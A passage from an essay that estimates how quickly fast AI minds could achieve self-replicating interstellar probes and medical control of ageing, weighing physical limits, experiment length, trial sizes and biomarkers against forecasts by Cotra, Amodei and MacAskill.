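The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's title come after the swarm is complete. They calculate that six hours of sunlight would then be enough to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy reachable at 80% of the speed of light. That takes about 1.5 billion probes, two for each galaxy.

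The result depends heavily on the weight of the machine that has to arrive. They assume a 30-gram replicator, partly because an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still build an oak tree. A probe that uses nuclear fusion to slow this replicator down must weigh 15 tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design by Freitas that would need 500 years to copy itself. Launching that machine instead would take the swarm's entire output for 11,400 years. The smallest design they mention weighs far less than a bacterium, but they know of no way to engineer it.

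*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) treats this and related work as showing that such probes are feasible, as long as today's physics and cosmology are right.

Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two could refer to a large probe able to stop and copy itself at another star, or to a tiny craft with no means of stopping. A single 15-tonne probe at 80% of the speed of light has 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than a year and a half of the world's present energy use. A launcher that wasted half its power would need twice that, so industry would have to grow many times larger before it could launch such a probe. A one-gram craft at the same speed would have only about 17 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and could come much sooner.

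Testing is also slow. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a probe at that speed would take over five years to arrive, and its first report would take another four to come back. If the replicator failed to copy itself there, its designers would learn this almost ten years after launch. They could test the replicator on asteroids first, but a test of the whole journey would take nearly ten million subjective years for a mind at s = 1,000,000.

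### Medical control of ageing

Medical control of ageing here means treatments that keep a person's yearly risk of dying steady as they get older. In adults, that risk doubles roughly every eight years. Controlling ageing might need much less construction than a Dyson swarm, since a few grams of a drug may be enough for one patient. The difficulty is finding out whether a treatment works.

Experiments on long-lived animals can take decades. Mice live for two or three years, so a researcher can follow many generations of them, but treatments that work in mice often fail in people. Rhesus monkeys are more closely related to us and commonly live for 25 years or more in captivity. In the late 1980s, the US National Institute on Aging and the University of Wisconsin each began testing whether monkeys that ate less would live longer. Wisconsin reported in 2009 that fewer of these monkeys had died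 of age-related causes, but the institute reported in 2012 that its monkeys had not lived longer. In a joint analysis published in 2017, the two teams attributed much of the disagreement to differences in the monkeys' diets and in how much the comparison animals ate. The research had taken 30 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for the monkeys to grow old.

Trials can be shorter if they include far more people. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, and researchers give it to half of a group of 65-year-olds, who have a 1.5% chance of dying in the next year. After one year, the treated people are biologically only half a year younger than the others. Averaged over that year, their death rate is about 2% lower, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. The gap widens every year the trial continues. The table shows roughly how many people the researchers would need for an 80% chance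 of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

| Length of trial | Average reduction in death rate | Deaths needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 67,000 | 4.3 million |
| 3 years | 6% | 7,400 | 150,000 |
| 10 years | 19% | 670 | 3,500 |

To cut the trial from ten years to one, the researchers would need more than 1,000 times as many people. Even a company that could afford a trial that large might hesitate to give a new drug to two million healthy volunteers.

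### What a biomarker could save

A biomarker of ageing would let researchers measure the effect without waiting for deaths. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical tags on DNA. If a marker gave a person's biological age with a typical error of three years, researchers could detect the half-year difference between the groups after one year with about 1,100 people instead of 4.3 million.

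But the marker has to track aging in treated people as well as in people who age normally. A drug might change the tags on DNA without changing how the body ages, much as dyeing someone's hair makes them look younger. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers ran a placebo-controlled trial, more than twice as many patients died on the two main drugs as on the placebo.

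To validate a marker of ageing, researchers must show that when a treatment changes the marker, death rates later change correspondingly. A fast mind could look for this evidence in frozen blood from old drug trials that followed patients for decades. If those samples were good enough, it might find and check a marker in weeks. If not, at least one new trial would have to run for years before shorter trials using the marker could begin, and the marker might prove reliable only for drugs that work in the same way as the one tested.

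| Scenario | Serial work (W) | Experiments (Nτ) | Construction (B) | Total at s = 100 | Total at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a validated marker | 500 years | 5 rounds of 1 year | 2 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Slow, without one | 1,000 years | 10 rounds of 10 years | 5 years | 115 years | 105 years |

The total time here depends mostly on τ, the length of each round. Without a marker, even an infinitely fast mind would wait more than a century, and raising s to a million shortens the total by less than a tenth. With a marker, the experiments take as long as the thinking at s = 100, and a higher speedup saves five of the 12 years.

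In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested in 2024 that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years within five to ten years of powerful AI. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, that some drugs already lengthen the lives of rats considerably, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He guesses that reliable biomarkers of ageing are the most important thing still missing, which fits the calculation above. The comparison with the last century is weaker, as he partly acknowledges, because much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. No one could confirm a lifespan of 150 within ten years, since a person aged 70 when the treatment arrived would take another 80 years to reach 150. Doctors would have to rely on biomarkers and death rates in the meantime.

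Amodei's forecast covers health but gives no dates for star-scale engineering or interstellar probes. He says he wanted to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because talk of uploaded minds and space exploration leads people to take the subject less seriously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also list much longer healthy lives among the possible gains, but they forecast a century of progress in a decade without giving a date for any one treatment.

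### When one technology speeds up another

These estimates treat the three technologies separately, but an early success with one could shorten the wait for the others. For example, small self-copying machines might cut a swarm's doubling time from a month to a week. In the fast scenario, the 44 doublings would then take ten months instead of nearly four years. That would reduce the total at s = 1,000,000 from 12 years to nine, most of which would go to the experiments and the first mine.

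For ageing, the change could be larger, because it might remove the need to wait. If doctors had machines that could inspect and repair tissue cell by cell, they could try to undo the damage of ageing instead of slowing it. A surgeon who clears a blocked artery can see at once that blood is flowing again. A trial of such repairs could produce useful results within weeks, although it would take much longer to learn whether other kinds of damage were still building up.

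In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Cotra also made a forecast with a later deadline, giving a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will have changed as much as it has since the time of hunter-gatherers, or by something like 10,000 years of progress. If superhuman AI arrived in 2030, that would leave 20 years. At either speedup, all three fast scenarios fit within 20 years, while the slow scenarios for the Dyson swarm and for ageing take more than a century. The speedup determines whether the deadline is met only for the slow assembler, which would take 120 years at s = 100 and just under 20 at a million.
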